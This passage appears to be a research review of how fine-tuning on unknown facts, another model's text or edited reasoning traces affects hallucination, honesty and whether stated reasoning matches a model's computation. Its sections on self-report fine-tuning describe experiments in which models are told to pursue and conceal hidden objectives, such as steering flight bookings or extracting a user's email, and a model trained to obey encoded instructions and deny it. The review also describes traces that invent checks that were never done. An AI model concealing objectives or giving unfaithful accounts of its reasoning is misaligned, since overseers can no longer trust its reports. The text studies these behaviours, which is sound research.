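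Goldberg (2023) explained the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may simply memorise that answer, which does little harm. If it generalises instead, it learns to make up answers. Goldberg added that a student model trained on a teacher's answers can also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the teacher declined them. He and Schulman both favoured reinforcement learning as the remedy, since most made-up answers would score badly.

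### Measuring the effect

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in a controlled experiment. The experiment used Google's PaLM 2-S and closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights without consulting a document. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set built from Wikidata facts about people, places and works.

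To test which facts the model could already recall, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They called a fact highly known if all ten of the most probable answers were correct, and maybe known if only some were. A fact was weakly known if only random samples were ever correct, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. For example, the founder of Science of Mind was highly known, while Benedict's location in Hubbard County was unknown. About 24% of the facts were highly known and 36% were unknown.

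The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained the model on each for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions were about people and places that weren't in the training sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned before this training. Lower test accuracy therefore meant that the model was now wrong about facts it had once known, which is how Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination here.

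The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the early stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could by itself explain the lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unknown facts and training on the rest, and found that unknown facts lowered accuracy only once the model had learned them. At the early stopping point, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown facts were more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts in the original set.

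A simple equation, fitted to results from every epoch and every training set, describes the relationship well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

According to this equation, learning the unknown half of a training set lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, close to the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of questions absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds it included.

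Training on one category at a time gave the clearest contrast. Each cell shows accuracy at the early stopping point, then after 50 epochs.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

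The best training set was the one with facts the model only sometimes got right, so text that is already easy for a model is not always the best text to train it on.

Replacing the training answers that the model didn't know with "I don't know" also helped. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, it answered slightly fewer questions, with the same accuracy.

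### What a model answers when it does not know

Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured damage to facts the model had already learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model answers questions whose answers it never learned. Learning many unrelated facts is hard, but a model can lower its loss on them just by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues use "blind guess" for the single distribution of answers that, applied to every question, gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples.

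They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. A model that gives all four letters equal probability has a loss of log 4, or 1.39, on each unfamiliar question. Splitting its probability equally between B and C reduces the loss to log 2, or 0.69, without any new knowledge. On test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. The predictions of a second model, trained on unfamiliar examples with evenly spread answers, moved towards an even spread.

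In an experiment with trivia questions, one model was trained to answer "I don't know" only on unfamiliar questions. At test time, it gave that answer more often the less familiar a question was. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and its use of them was unrelated to what it knew. For a model to learn when to admit ignorance, the training examples therefore have to pair "I don't know" with questions it can't answer.

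Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to decline to answer. They gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so guessing at random among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when the reward for declining was also −3, and learned to decline when that reward was 0. Since both models trained on their own outputs, on-policy training did not by itself prevent ungrounded answers.

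The same reasoning applies to rejection sampling on correct answers, as in STaR. An answer of "I don't know" never passes the filter, but a random guess among four options passes a quarter of the time, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it.

### Unknown facts inside written reasoning

Dang, Hu and colleagues came closer to studying reasoning traces in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then used half of those for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 were new to the model when fine-tuning began, so the researchers did not have to estimate what it knew.

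In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the model on short questions and answers about all four attributes. The model got 54.9% of the test people's birth years right when the birth years in training came from people it knew, but only 25.2% when they came from people it didn't know. Accuracy fell much less on the other three attributes, for which training still used known people. Even a few unknown facts did severe harm if the model saw no known facts of the same kind, but mixing in known examples reduced the harm.

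Another experiment used step-by-step answers as training targets. For a question about the tenth anniversary of someone's death, the target gave the year of death, added ten and stated the result. When the people in the training examples were unknown to the model, accuracy on this task fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. On a task asking which of two people died first, it fell only from 91.4% to 84.9%, perhaps because a rough idea of the dates is often enough.

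Dang and colleagues scored only the final answers. A model that wrote the wrong year and correctly added ten would get the same score as one that ignored the year it had written, even though only the first model's answer follows from its trace. The experiment shows that unknown facts in a trace can ruin accuracy, but not how they affect faithfulness.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers measured its attention to the person's name when it began to write the fact. This attention fell along with accuracy. The finding fits *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024), which showed mathematically that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right fact.

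The damage was also partly reversible. Dang and colleagues trained a model on only unknown facts, then on known facts, which made up the last 20% of the training data. The model became nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same data in shuffled order. Ending with known facts helped even with kinds of fact they did not cover, which suggests that the model had kept much of its knowledge but had stopped retrieving it properly.

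The harm spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. Performance fell by 16.6% when the researchers changed a task's meaning but kept similar words, and by 6.7% when they kept its meaning but used quite different words.

### A habit of guessing, or damaged memories?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the model learns a habit at all. They first reproduced the original effect in smaller open-weight models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

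Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching models facts about invented places reduced their accuracy on real places much more when the invented names were realistic. This suggests that the cause isn't a general habit of answering without grounds, since the effect of such a habit shouldn't depend on what the new facts are about. The models were taught the countries of places with either realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They learned both sets completely. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for names that mixed the two styles, and 10.3 for fully realistic names.

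Their explanation is interference between similar memories. Suppose a network stores each subject as a vector k and links it to an answer. A small training step on a new fact then changes the score of an answer y to an old question by roughly

Δscore(y) = η · A(y) · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, A(y) is how strongly the new fact pushes the output towards y, and the last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the output for Milan towards Greece, because the two subjects' vectors are similar. The vector for a random identifier overlaps much less with Milan's, so learning a fact about that identifier has little effect on the output for Milan.

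This is good evidence about why models lose facts they knew, but it does not rule out a learned habit of guessing. The invented identifiers look so unlike real names that a model might learn to guess only when asked about identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues also tested questions the model had once answered correctly, whereas Kang and colleagues' blind guess concerns questions the model could never answer. A model can lose facts it knew and also learn to guess.

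Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the forgetting without changing the training text. They saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalised the model in later training when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The drop shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Outside text with unknown content therefore need not cause much forgetting if the training method limits how far the model's outputs shift.

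### Rewriting text to match what a model knows

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extended the work from one-line answers to ordinary assistant responses. In its main method, an outside model, GPT-5-mini, splits each human-written response into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that needs knowledge. The student answers every question twice. If its answers don't consistently recover a claim, GPT-5-mini rewrites the response without that claim, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

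They compared this with training on the student's own unfiltered answers to factual questions. If the risk depended on who wrote the training text, the student's own answers should have been safer. The table shows the results when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Training text | Claims with support | Refusals | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human responses | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
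| The student's own answers | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| Human responses without the unknown claims | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

Training on the rewritten text produced the most accurate biographies, but the model refused half the requests. Training on the student's own answers didn't help, probably because they included false claims. Checking those answers against Wikipedia and rewriting them from the supported claims raised accuracy to 42.3%.

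Another experiment kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied only the claims in the training responses. When all the claims that needed knowledge were known, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When all were unknown, it refused only 4, and 39.1% of its claims were supported. Interference between memories does not obviously explain why refusals nearly vanished. The result looks more like that of Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, because training on unknown claims meant that unknown content appeared both in responses and behind refusals, so refusals no longer distinguished unknown content from known. However, accuracy was almost the same when half the claims were unknown as when all were, so the effect was not linear, unlike the one Gekhman and colleagues found. The responses also differed in length, averaging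 16.5 claims when all were known and 12.6 when none were.

### How far the argument carries over to reasoning

In rewritten reasoning, a step the student could not have written itself, such as the jump to 408, corresponds to an unknown fact. So does a reason that was not the student's own, as when a trace shows the arithmetic as the source of an answer that came from the professor.

In a closed-book test, a fact has to come from the weights, but a written reasoning step stays in the text, where every later token can use it, so even an invented step can become part of the computation. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to state atomic numbers it doesn't know. Asked to add the atomic numbers of osmium and carbon, it might write "Osmium is element 78 and carbon is element 6. 78 + 6 = 84." Osmium is really element 76, so the 78 is a hallucination. But if changing it to 76 would change the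 answer to 82, the answer depends on the trace. The reasoning is then faithful even though it is wrong, and a reader can see where the mistake came in.

An invented step threatens faithfulness more when nothing later relies on it. For example, a trace might end with "I checked this by substituting it back into the equation" when the text contains no substitution. A student model trained on such traces can lower its loss by learning to write that sentence without doing the check. Readers would then see evidence of care that played no part in producing the answer.

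Kang and colleagues' result suggests that a model with no usable information about why it chose an answer might invent reasons, giving whichever ones are common in its training traces, because that is the easiest thing to learn. The analogy is weaker for planted hints. The professor's remark is in the prompt, so the model could learn to mention the remark whenever it uses it, whereas the model has no source for an unknown fact.

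A student model is probably slow to learn steps it can't derive, just as models are slow to learn unknown facts, which would make short fine-tuning safer than long. It may not be as slow to learn unfamiliar wording. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the models picked up the question-and-answer format within an epoch or two, well before they learned the new facts. A student might likewise adopt an editor's style quickly but take longer to learn the steps it can't derive, if it learns them at all.

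There is less reason to expect the harm from edited traces to increase linearly, since dependence in Wang, Alazali and Zhong's arithmetic networks fell abruptly past a threshold. It is more plausible that the damage spreads by similarity. Edited traces would then mostly affect questions and reasoning worded like them, and a faithfulness test on very different material could miss the problem.

The remedies may carry over too. The equivalent of "I don't know" would be a step such as "I am guessing this figure", placed only where the student can't work the figure out. An editor could also replace a jump the student can't make with smaller steps. Becker and colleagues' results support this kind of editing for facts, and they count against a general rule that a model's own text is safer than rewritten text. We can learn little from them about rewriting a model's reasons, because deleting an unknown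 claim from a biography doesn't hide how the model reached an answer.

### A direct test

All these experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether they followed from the reasoning. A direct test would sort traces by how likely the student is to write them, train a separate copy of the student on each group, and then measure each copy's faithfulness.

The obvious score is the student's average loss per token over a trace of n tokens:

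s(t) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

This average can mislead because style can outweigh content. If the student gives 199 tokens of a 200-token trace a probability of 0.9 and one crucial number a probability of 0.001, the average loss is about 0.14. A trace with only easy steps but an unfamiliar style, where every token has a probability of 0.7, has an average loss of about 0.36. Sorting by the average would put the trace with the improbable number in the easier group.

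A better approach would apply Gekhman and colleagues' sorting method to individual steps. For each step in a trace, the researcher would give the student the question and the preceding steps, sample many continuations, and count how often they reach the same result as that step. The researcher would then group the traces by their lowest count.

The groups would need the same questions and final answers, because hard questions tend to have hard steps and also affect how much a model depends on its trace. Each question would therefore need several correct traces of similar length. Another group, with the easy traces reworded in an unfamiliar style, would separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of steps the model can't reach.

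After training, each copy would write its own traces for new questions, and the researcher would measure dependence and disclosure. Testing at several points in training would be worthwhile, because the harm appeared late in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

If the copy trained on unreachable steps depended less on its traces than the other copies did at similar accuracy, the analogy with unknown facts would hold for faithfulness. If its accuracy fell but inserting mistakes into its traces still changed its answers, it would be hallucinating steps and then using them, so its stated reasoning would still be connected to its computation. If training on the reworded easy traces lowered dependence just as much, unfamiliar wording would be enough to cause the drop.

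## A matched comparison of supplied and self-made errors in honesty training

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared outside text with a model's own text in a closely related task, honesty training. They fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers, one using wrong answers from outside and the other using the model's own mistakes. The version trained on outside answers made far more factual errors, but it was also much better at admitting things its instructions told it to conceal.

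### Training a model to admit mistakes

The method is self-report fine-tuning, which Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced in *Spilling the Beans*. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned these into 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. For example, when asked for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, the assistant answers "necrosis" in one conversation and then confirms it, while in another it answers "apoptosis" and then admits that this was false. The training targets include the first answer as well as the admission, so half of the examples teach the model to give a false answer.

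Li and colleagues then tested the model on tasks very different from the training data. In the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, they gave the model a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task it had to book visitors' flights on American Airlines even though other airlines were much cheaper. In another it worked as a tutor and had to obtain the user's email address. Afterward, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

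They scored the replies with F1, which is 1 when a model admits every hidden objective and never admits to one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The fine-tuned model was still just as good at carrying out the hidden objectives.

### Changing only the source of the wrong answer

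Chaurasia and colleagues wanted to keep the honesty without teaching the model to give false answers. They ran GPT-4.1 ten times on each question in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. The model gives both right and wrong answers to such questions, so there are real mistakes to train on.

The researchers built two matched pairs of training sets, one in multiple-choice format, with 1,188 examples from 594 questions, and one in free-form format, with 976 examples from 488 questions. In each pair, the off-policy version used a wrong option that the model had never chosen, while the on-policy version used one of the wrong answers it had given. The questions, wording and conversation format were identical. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set with the same settings.

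Ten samples can't establish that a model never gives an answer. An option that GPT-4.1 picks 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. So some of the supplied errors may have been answers the model occasionally gives, which would make the two versions slightly more alike than their labels suggest.

The two projects also use the terms on-policy and off-policy in opposite ways. Li and colleagues call the errors in their original recipe on-policy because the model learns to produce them during training. Chaurasia and colleagues call the same kind of error off-policy because it came from outside the model. Supplied errors seem to help only if the model also learns to make them. In one of the earlier results, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and showed it the false answers without training on them. Detection of hidden objectives fell sharply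 on two of the four tasks, and asking about details recovered nothing on any of the four.

### Less reliable answers, better admissions

Chaurasia and colleagues tested factual reliability on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using only those that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The off-policy model got 48% of them wrong, the on-policy model 11%, and a model trained with the original 2025 recipe 43%. The post gives the original GPT-4.1's error rate as 9% in its results but as "essentially 0%" in its introduction. The 9% may come from asking the questions again, since a model can miss a question it once got right. Depending on the baseline, on-policy training therefore added about 2 or 11 percentage points, and off-policy training added at least 39.

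The 48% is close to the share of false first answers in the original recipe, which suggests the model learned to answer falsely about half the time. It probably retained the facts. Li and colleagues' model gave false answers to 39% of new questions like those in its training data, but when shown right and wrong answers, it judged 96% of them correctly. It also matched the original GPT-4.1 on three hard benchmarks when prompted to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it often gave short answers with no written reasoning and scored lower. The damage therefore differs from the hallucination caused by training on unknown facts, where a model either lacks the answer or can no longer retrieve it.

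The on-policy data required a much smaller change. GPT-4.1 already got these questions wrong 20% to 60% of the time, so a training set in which half of the first answers were wrong was close to its normal behaviour. A mistake that the model makes 30% of the time has a loss of about 1.2, compared with about 6.9 for an answer that it gives once in a thousand attempts.

The off-policy version did better on the honesty tests. In one of them, Chaurasia and colleagues presented a right or wrong answer to each of 100 new exam questions as the model's own, then asked the model whether the answer was true. Their score, discrimination, is the percentage of wrong answers the model disowns minus the percentage of right answers it disowns, so a model that disowns every answer would score 0.

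With no system prompt, every model did well, including the original GPT-4.1. When the models were prompted to defend their answers, only the original failed. But when they were prompted to argue for their answers and conceal any mistakes, the off-policy version scored 48, while the on-policy version and the original each scored 5. If about 50 questions had right answers and 50 had wrong ones, the choice of questions would give each score a standard error of at most 10 points, so that choice is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap.

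The gap was even wider on the two tutoring tasks with hidden objectives, in which the model had to obtain an email address or promote a link. The off-policy version came close to the maximum F1 score and was the only one that reliably revealed the objective when asked open-ended questions.

Chaurasia and colleagues measured factual errors on the free-form pair and apparently ran the honesty tests on the multiple-choice pair. If so, the factual-error and honesty results come from different copies of GPT-4.1. This is less of a concern because the original recipe produced both effects in a single model.

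### Two explanations that failed

The model's belief in its own mistakes does not seem to explain why on-policy training worked less well than off-policy training. If the model believed a wrong answer, training it to call that answer false would not teach it to admit an error, because it would still take the answer to be true. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this explanation with two on-policy training sets of equal difficulty. The model's average belief in the wrong answer was 0.13 in one set, meaning that it gave that answer only occasionally, and 0.65 in the other. If belief were the obstacle, the first set should have worked better, but the two trained models had nearly the same F1 score on the hidden-objective tasks, and both scored far below the model trained off-policy.

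This is a weak test, as Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge. It used few examples and one evaluation, and even a belief of 0.13 is well above the near-zero belief in the supplied answers, so most of the effect of belief could occur between those two levels. The 0.65 set can't have come from the main pool of questions if belief means the share of samples that give a particular answer. The model got every question in that pool right at least 40% of the time, so no wrong answer could have had a share above 0.6.

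The other explanation was that on-policy training teaches the model a narrow reflex of rejecting its own answers but not anyone else's. Chaurasia and colleagues showed both models wrong answers that the model gives and wrong answers that it never gives, and asked whether each was correct. Both rejected 89% of the wrong answers that the model never gives, so on-policy training had not taught this reflex. For the model's own wrong answers, the on-policy version rejected 47% and the off-policy version 27%.

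That last result complicates the claim that supplied errors produce more honesty. A model's mistakes in normal use are its own, and here the on-policy version admitted more of them. But the comparison doesn't include how often each version rejected its own correct answers, so some of the advantage could come from a general tendency to reject familiar answers.

Chaurasia and colleagues tentatively suggest that honesty carries over to new settings when the trained reports agree with what the model believes. Li and colleagues had already found evidence for this. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. In one training set, the model learned to report, correctly, that this answer was false. In the other, it learned to report that the answer was true, which matched its belief. The factually correct reports removed most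 of the effect on hidden objectives, and the false reports that matched the model's belief restored much of it. This result is hard to reconcile with the failed belief test, because on this account an answer the model rarely gives should have worked better than one it usually gives.

### Other possible causes of the gap

The two tests that separated the two versions most clearly both used a system prompt that told the model to conceal something, so a model that follows system prompts less closely would look more honest in them. Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuning lowered the rate at which the model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user request from 72% to 61%, and that training on false first answers caused the drop. They doubt that the drop is the main reason for the admissions, but it could explain part of the difference between 48 and 5, since the off-policy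 version had to change its first answers far more. A test in which honesty doesn't require disobeying the system prompt would show whether it does.

Training can also increase the number of admissions without making them more accurate. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, applied self-report fine-tuning to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They had first trained it to obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt, such as "express yourself in Polish", and to deny doing so. The fine-tuning used false answers to questions that the model always got right, so these errors were also supplied. On 176 prompts with a hidden instruction, the confession rate rose from 0.6% to 58.5%, while the rate of obeying the instruction fell from 81% to 8%. That is 103 confessions and 14 cases of obedience, so the model had ignored the instruction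 in at least 89 of the cases where it confessed. It also confessed on 28% of the prompts that had no hidden instruction.

Some of these confessions reused wording from the training data, such as "Yes, my last answer was not the truth." The model had learned to produce an admission regardless of what it had done, which is a clear failure of disclosure. Basani and colleagues had no on-policy version for comparison, so this failure isn't evidence about the source of the errors. Ordinary instruction data erased the hidden behaviour just as thoroughly, so the honesty training wasn't the only thing that could have removed it.

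Chaurasia and colleagues tested one closed model and mostly used one random seed, which is a serious limitation for this kind of behaviour. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, using the same reinforcement learning procedure with a new seed each time. Across these runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures.

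The reward in those runs did not depend on admissions, whereas self-report fine-tuning trains them directly, so they should vary less between runs. Feng and colleagues found that use of even a stock phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied widely between runs when nothing in the prompt determined it, and became almost perfectly repeatable when training tied it to an explicit marker. But none of the training examples in self-report fine-tuning mention hidden objectives. Transfer to hidden-objective tasks is therefore the result most likely to change with another seed, and it is also where the two versions differed most.

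### From reports about answers to reasoning traces

The off-policy version gave worse answers, but its reports followed the truth more closely under pressure. If training on outside text generally separated a model's words from its computation, the reports should have been worse too. The false answers that probably made up half of its training explain why its own answers got worse. Rewriting a trace while keeping its correct answer doesn't teach the model to answer falsely.

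However, the researchers wrote the admissions in both versions, and only the source of the wrong answer differed. The admissions are the model's account of itself, the part of the data that resembles a reasoning trace, so the experiment can't show whether a model's own accounts would have been safer than supplied ones. Li and colleagues' test with very hard questions is more informative because it kept the authorship of the reports fixed and changed only whether they agreed with the model's belief, which made a large difference. This suggests that rewriting a trace to add the true reason for an answer could help disclosure even though somebody else wrote the addition.

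It is less clear that such training would make a model reveal its reasoning. In the hidden-objective tasks, the objective was in the system prompt, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. Li and colleagues' model admitted having an objective whether or not it had carried the objective out. It could also report on conversations that the original GPT-4.1 had conducted, with only a small drop in detection, so it didn't need access to the computation that produced them. A professor's remark is also in the prompt, and this kind of honesty might lead a model to mention it. But a model can't report a sum that it did inside the network and left out of its trace unless it can tell that it did the sum.

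## What imitating another model's traces does to accuracy and to the steps

Most studies of training on outside traces measure whether the student gets more answers right, and a few check whether the steps it writes are true. Both are indirect evidence about faithfulness. A student's accuracy could rise even as its answers stop following from its traces, and a drop in accuracy need not mean that they follow less closely. But several of these studies keep the questions fixed and change only the traces, which helps separate the effect of an outside author from the effects of an unfamiliar style, a wrong step or an explanation written to fit a known answer.

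### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

In 2026, researchers investigated why fine-tuning on another model's outputs, which they call off-model SFT, often makes a model less capable. They trained student models on various teacher models' replies to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests, and tested them on unrelated tasks. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered with a single token. Some did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and Olympiads, and their scores fell more on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

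Qwen models got worse even when they imitated stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so a weaker teacher can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty of predicting the teacher's text doesn't explain the decline either, since a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers were harder for the student to predict than chat replies but did less damage. General damage to the weights is also unlikely. When the researchers marked two kinds of training data with different prompt tags, accuracy fell under one tag and held up under the other.

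The researchers tentatively concluded that the student model adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. Qwen models normally format their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped after training on replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen's developers had used reinforcement learning to make the models reason well in their own style, not in Llama's.

The best evidence for this is how quickly the students recovered. A little training on general chat replies that the student had written before the fine-tuning usually restored its mathematics scores. Starting the student's response with some of the original model's text also helped. Two of the Qwen3 models can answer with or without a trace, so the researchers trained them on the teacher's replies with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the test. This did less harm, presumably because the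 training had not changed the style of the traces. However, when the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the Qwen models recovered fully but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not.

Text can also be off-policy without coming from another model, and training on it doesn't always lower a model's capability. The researchers had each model answer in the voice of a pirate, then trained it on those answers without the pirate instruction. Capability dropped little or not at all, except on IFEval, which penalises pirate talk directly.

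Such a shallow, reversible change could still count as decoupling, because a model that ignores its trace is unfaithful for as long as it does so, even if an hour of retraining would fix it. But these experiments didn't measure dependence or disclosure. If anything, they suggest that the answers still depended on the traces. Scores held steady where the answer took one token, fell where it took pages of working, and rose again when the researchers supplied a better opening. A student model that worked out its answers separately from the text should have lost less accuracy from writing in a clumsy style. This is only an inference, since the fine-tuning may also have disrupted hidden computation that normally accompanies the text.

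The experiments don't show whether a student discloses what influenced its answer. A student could learn from its teacher not to mention a professor's remark, and retraining it on old chat replies might restore its mathematical ability without making it mention the remark again. The result with the tags is also a reason for caution when testing faithfulness, because a model with two styles of reasoning may be faithful in only one of them.

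A teacher can also do less damage by working from text the student has begun, as in on-policy distillation. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026), a small model trained on finance lost 5.7 points of general ability when it imitated the teacher's complete answers, but only 2.6 when the teacher responded to openings the student had written. It learned about as much finance either way.

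### Wrong answers in a familiar style

If unfamiliar text is hard to learn from, models might learn more from a flawed solution in a familiar style than from a perfect one in an unfamiliar style. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that they often do. They trained small models on correct solutions written by people and on solutions written by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using separate copies for the Gemma solutions with right and wrong final answers. They also had Gemma reword some of the human solutions without adding details.

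The table gives the percentage of test problems that the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, solved after each kind of training. Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, has no human-written solutions.

| Task | Human solutions | Gemma's, right answer | Gemma's, wrong answer | Human solutions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
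| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| MBPP (programming) | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Countdown | – | 36 | 16 | – |

Each figure is the best test score from any point in training, which inflates the scores in every column. The school mathematics sets were also small, with 594 solutions each. Still, the pattern held for Llama and for larger models. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 30% of the competition problems after training on human solutions, 37% after training on the reworded ones, and 34% after training on Gemma's own correct solutions.

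Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems in their reasoning, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, Gemma double-counted some of the ways to choose a programme of courses but still reached the correct total of 9.

A familiar style can't make up for reasoning that is wrong throughout. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct ones. The small model's score on competition problems fell from 23% when trained on no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, and to 8% when all were. Yet at the start of training, its loss was almost the same on the entirely flawed set (0.59) as on the correct set (0.57), and much higher on the human solutions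 (0.86). A student's initial loss on a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether the trace is worth learning.

Style may not explain the benefit of rewording either. The rewording made the human solutions only slightly easier for the model to predict, so it may have helped partly by making the steps clearer.

As for faithfulness, a trace that makes an arithmetic mistake and then reports the resulting wrong total still supports its own answer, and so does the double-counting trace, which added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. In the toy model of two routes to an answer, training on either trace would push the student towards using its text. The experiment also compares human-written text with model-written text. It doesn't compare the student's own text with text from another source, because the larger Gemma was an outside source for every student.

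### Rewriting the student's own traces

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a student model's own traces with edited versions of them. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempted 100,000 mathematics problems eight times each, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. GPT-5.2 then edited these solutions, under instructions to repair specific flaws and change as little as possible. It also wrote new solutions from scratch. Another set consisted of existing solutions to the same problems.

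The researchers trained with ordinary SFT and with dynamic fine-tuning, a variant that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks. Perplexity measures how hard the traces are for the student to predict, with 1 meaning perfectly predictable.

| Training traces | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning | Perplexity |
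|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 22.7% | 37.1% | 1.52 |
| Student's own, edited by GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 34.1% | 1.85 |
| Existing solutions | 16.7% | 31.3% | 1.89 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 30.0% | 2.69 |
| Student's own, edited by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | – | 38.2% | 1.78 |
| Student's own, edited by a larger Qwen model in the student's style | – | 39.1% | 1.46 |

Ordinary editing lowered accuracy by about 3 points under both ordinary SFT and dynamic fine-tuning, even though a model trained to score solutions rated the edited traces higher. With dynamic fine-tuning, two-thirds of that drop came from one of the five benchmarks. The case against traces written from scratch is weaker, because training on them worked slightly better than training on the student's own traces under ordinary SFT. They did badly only under dynamic fine-tuning, which by design gives little weight to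 words to which the student assigns low probability.

Editing in the student's own style gave higher accuracy than not editing, so another model's edits don't have to lower accuracy, and the repairs themselves were useful. The ordinary edits had replaced the student's loose layout with dense symbols, and Qian and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy to the difficulty of adapting to that unfamiliar style. Their results only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.2's edits in the student's style led to 4 points more accuracy than its ordinary edits, even though they were nearly as hard to predict and a judge rated them slightly less close in content to the originals.

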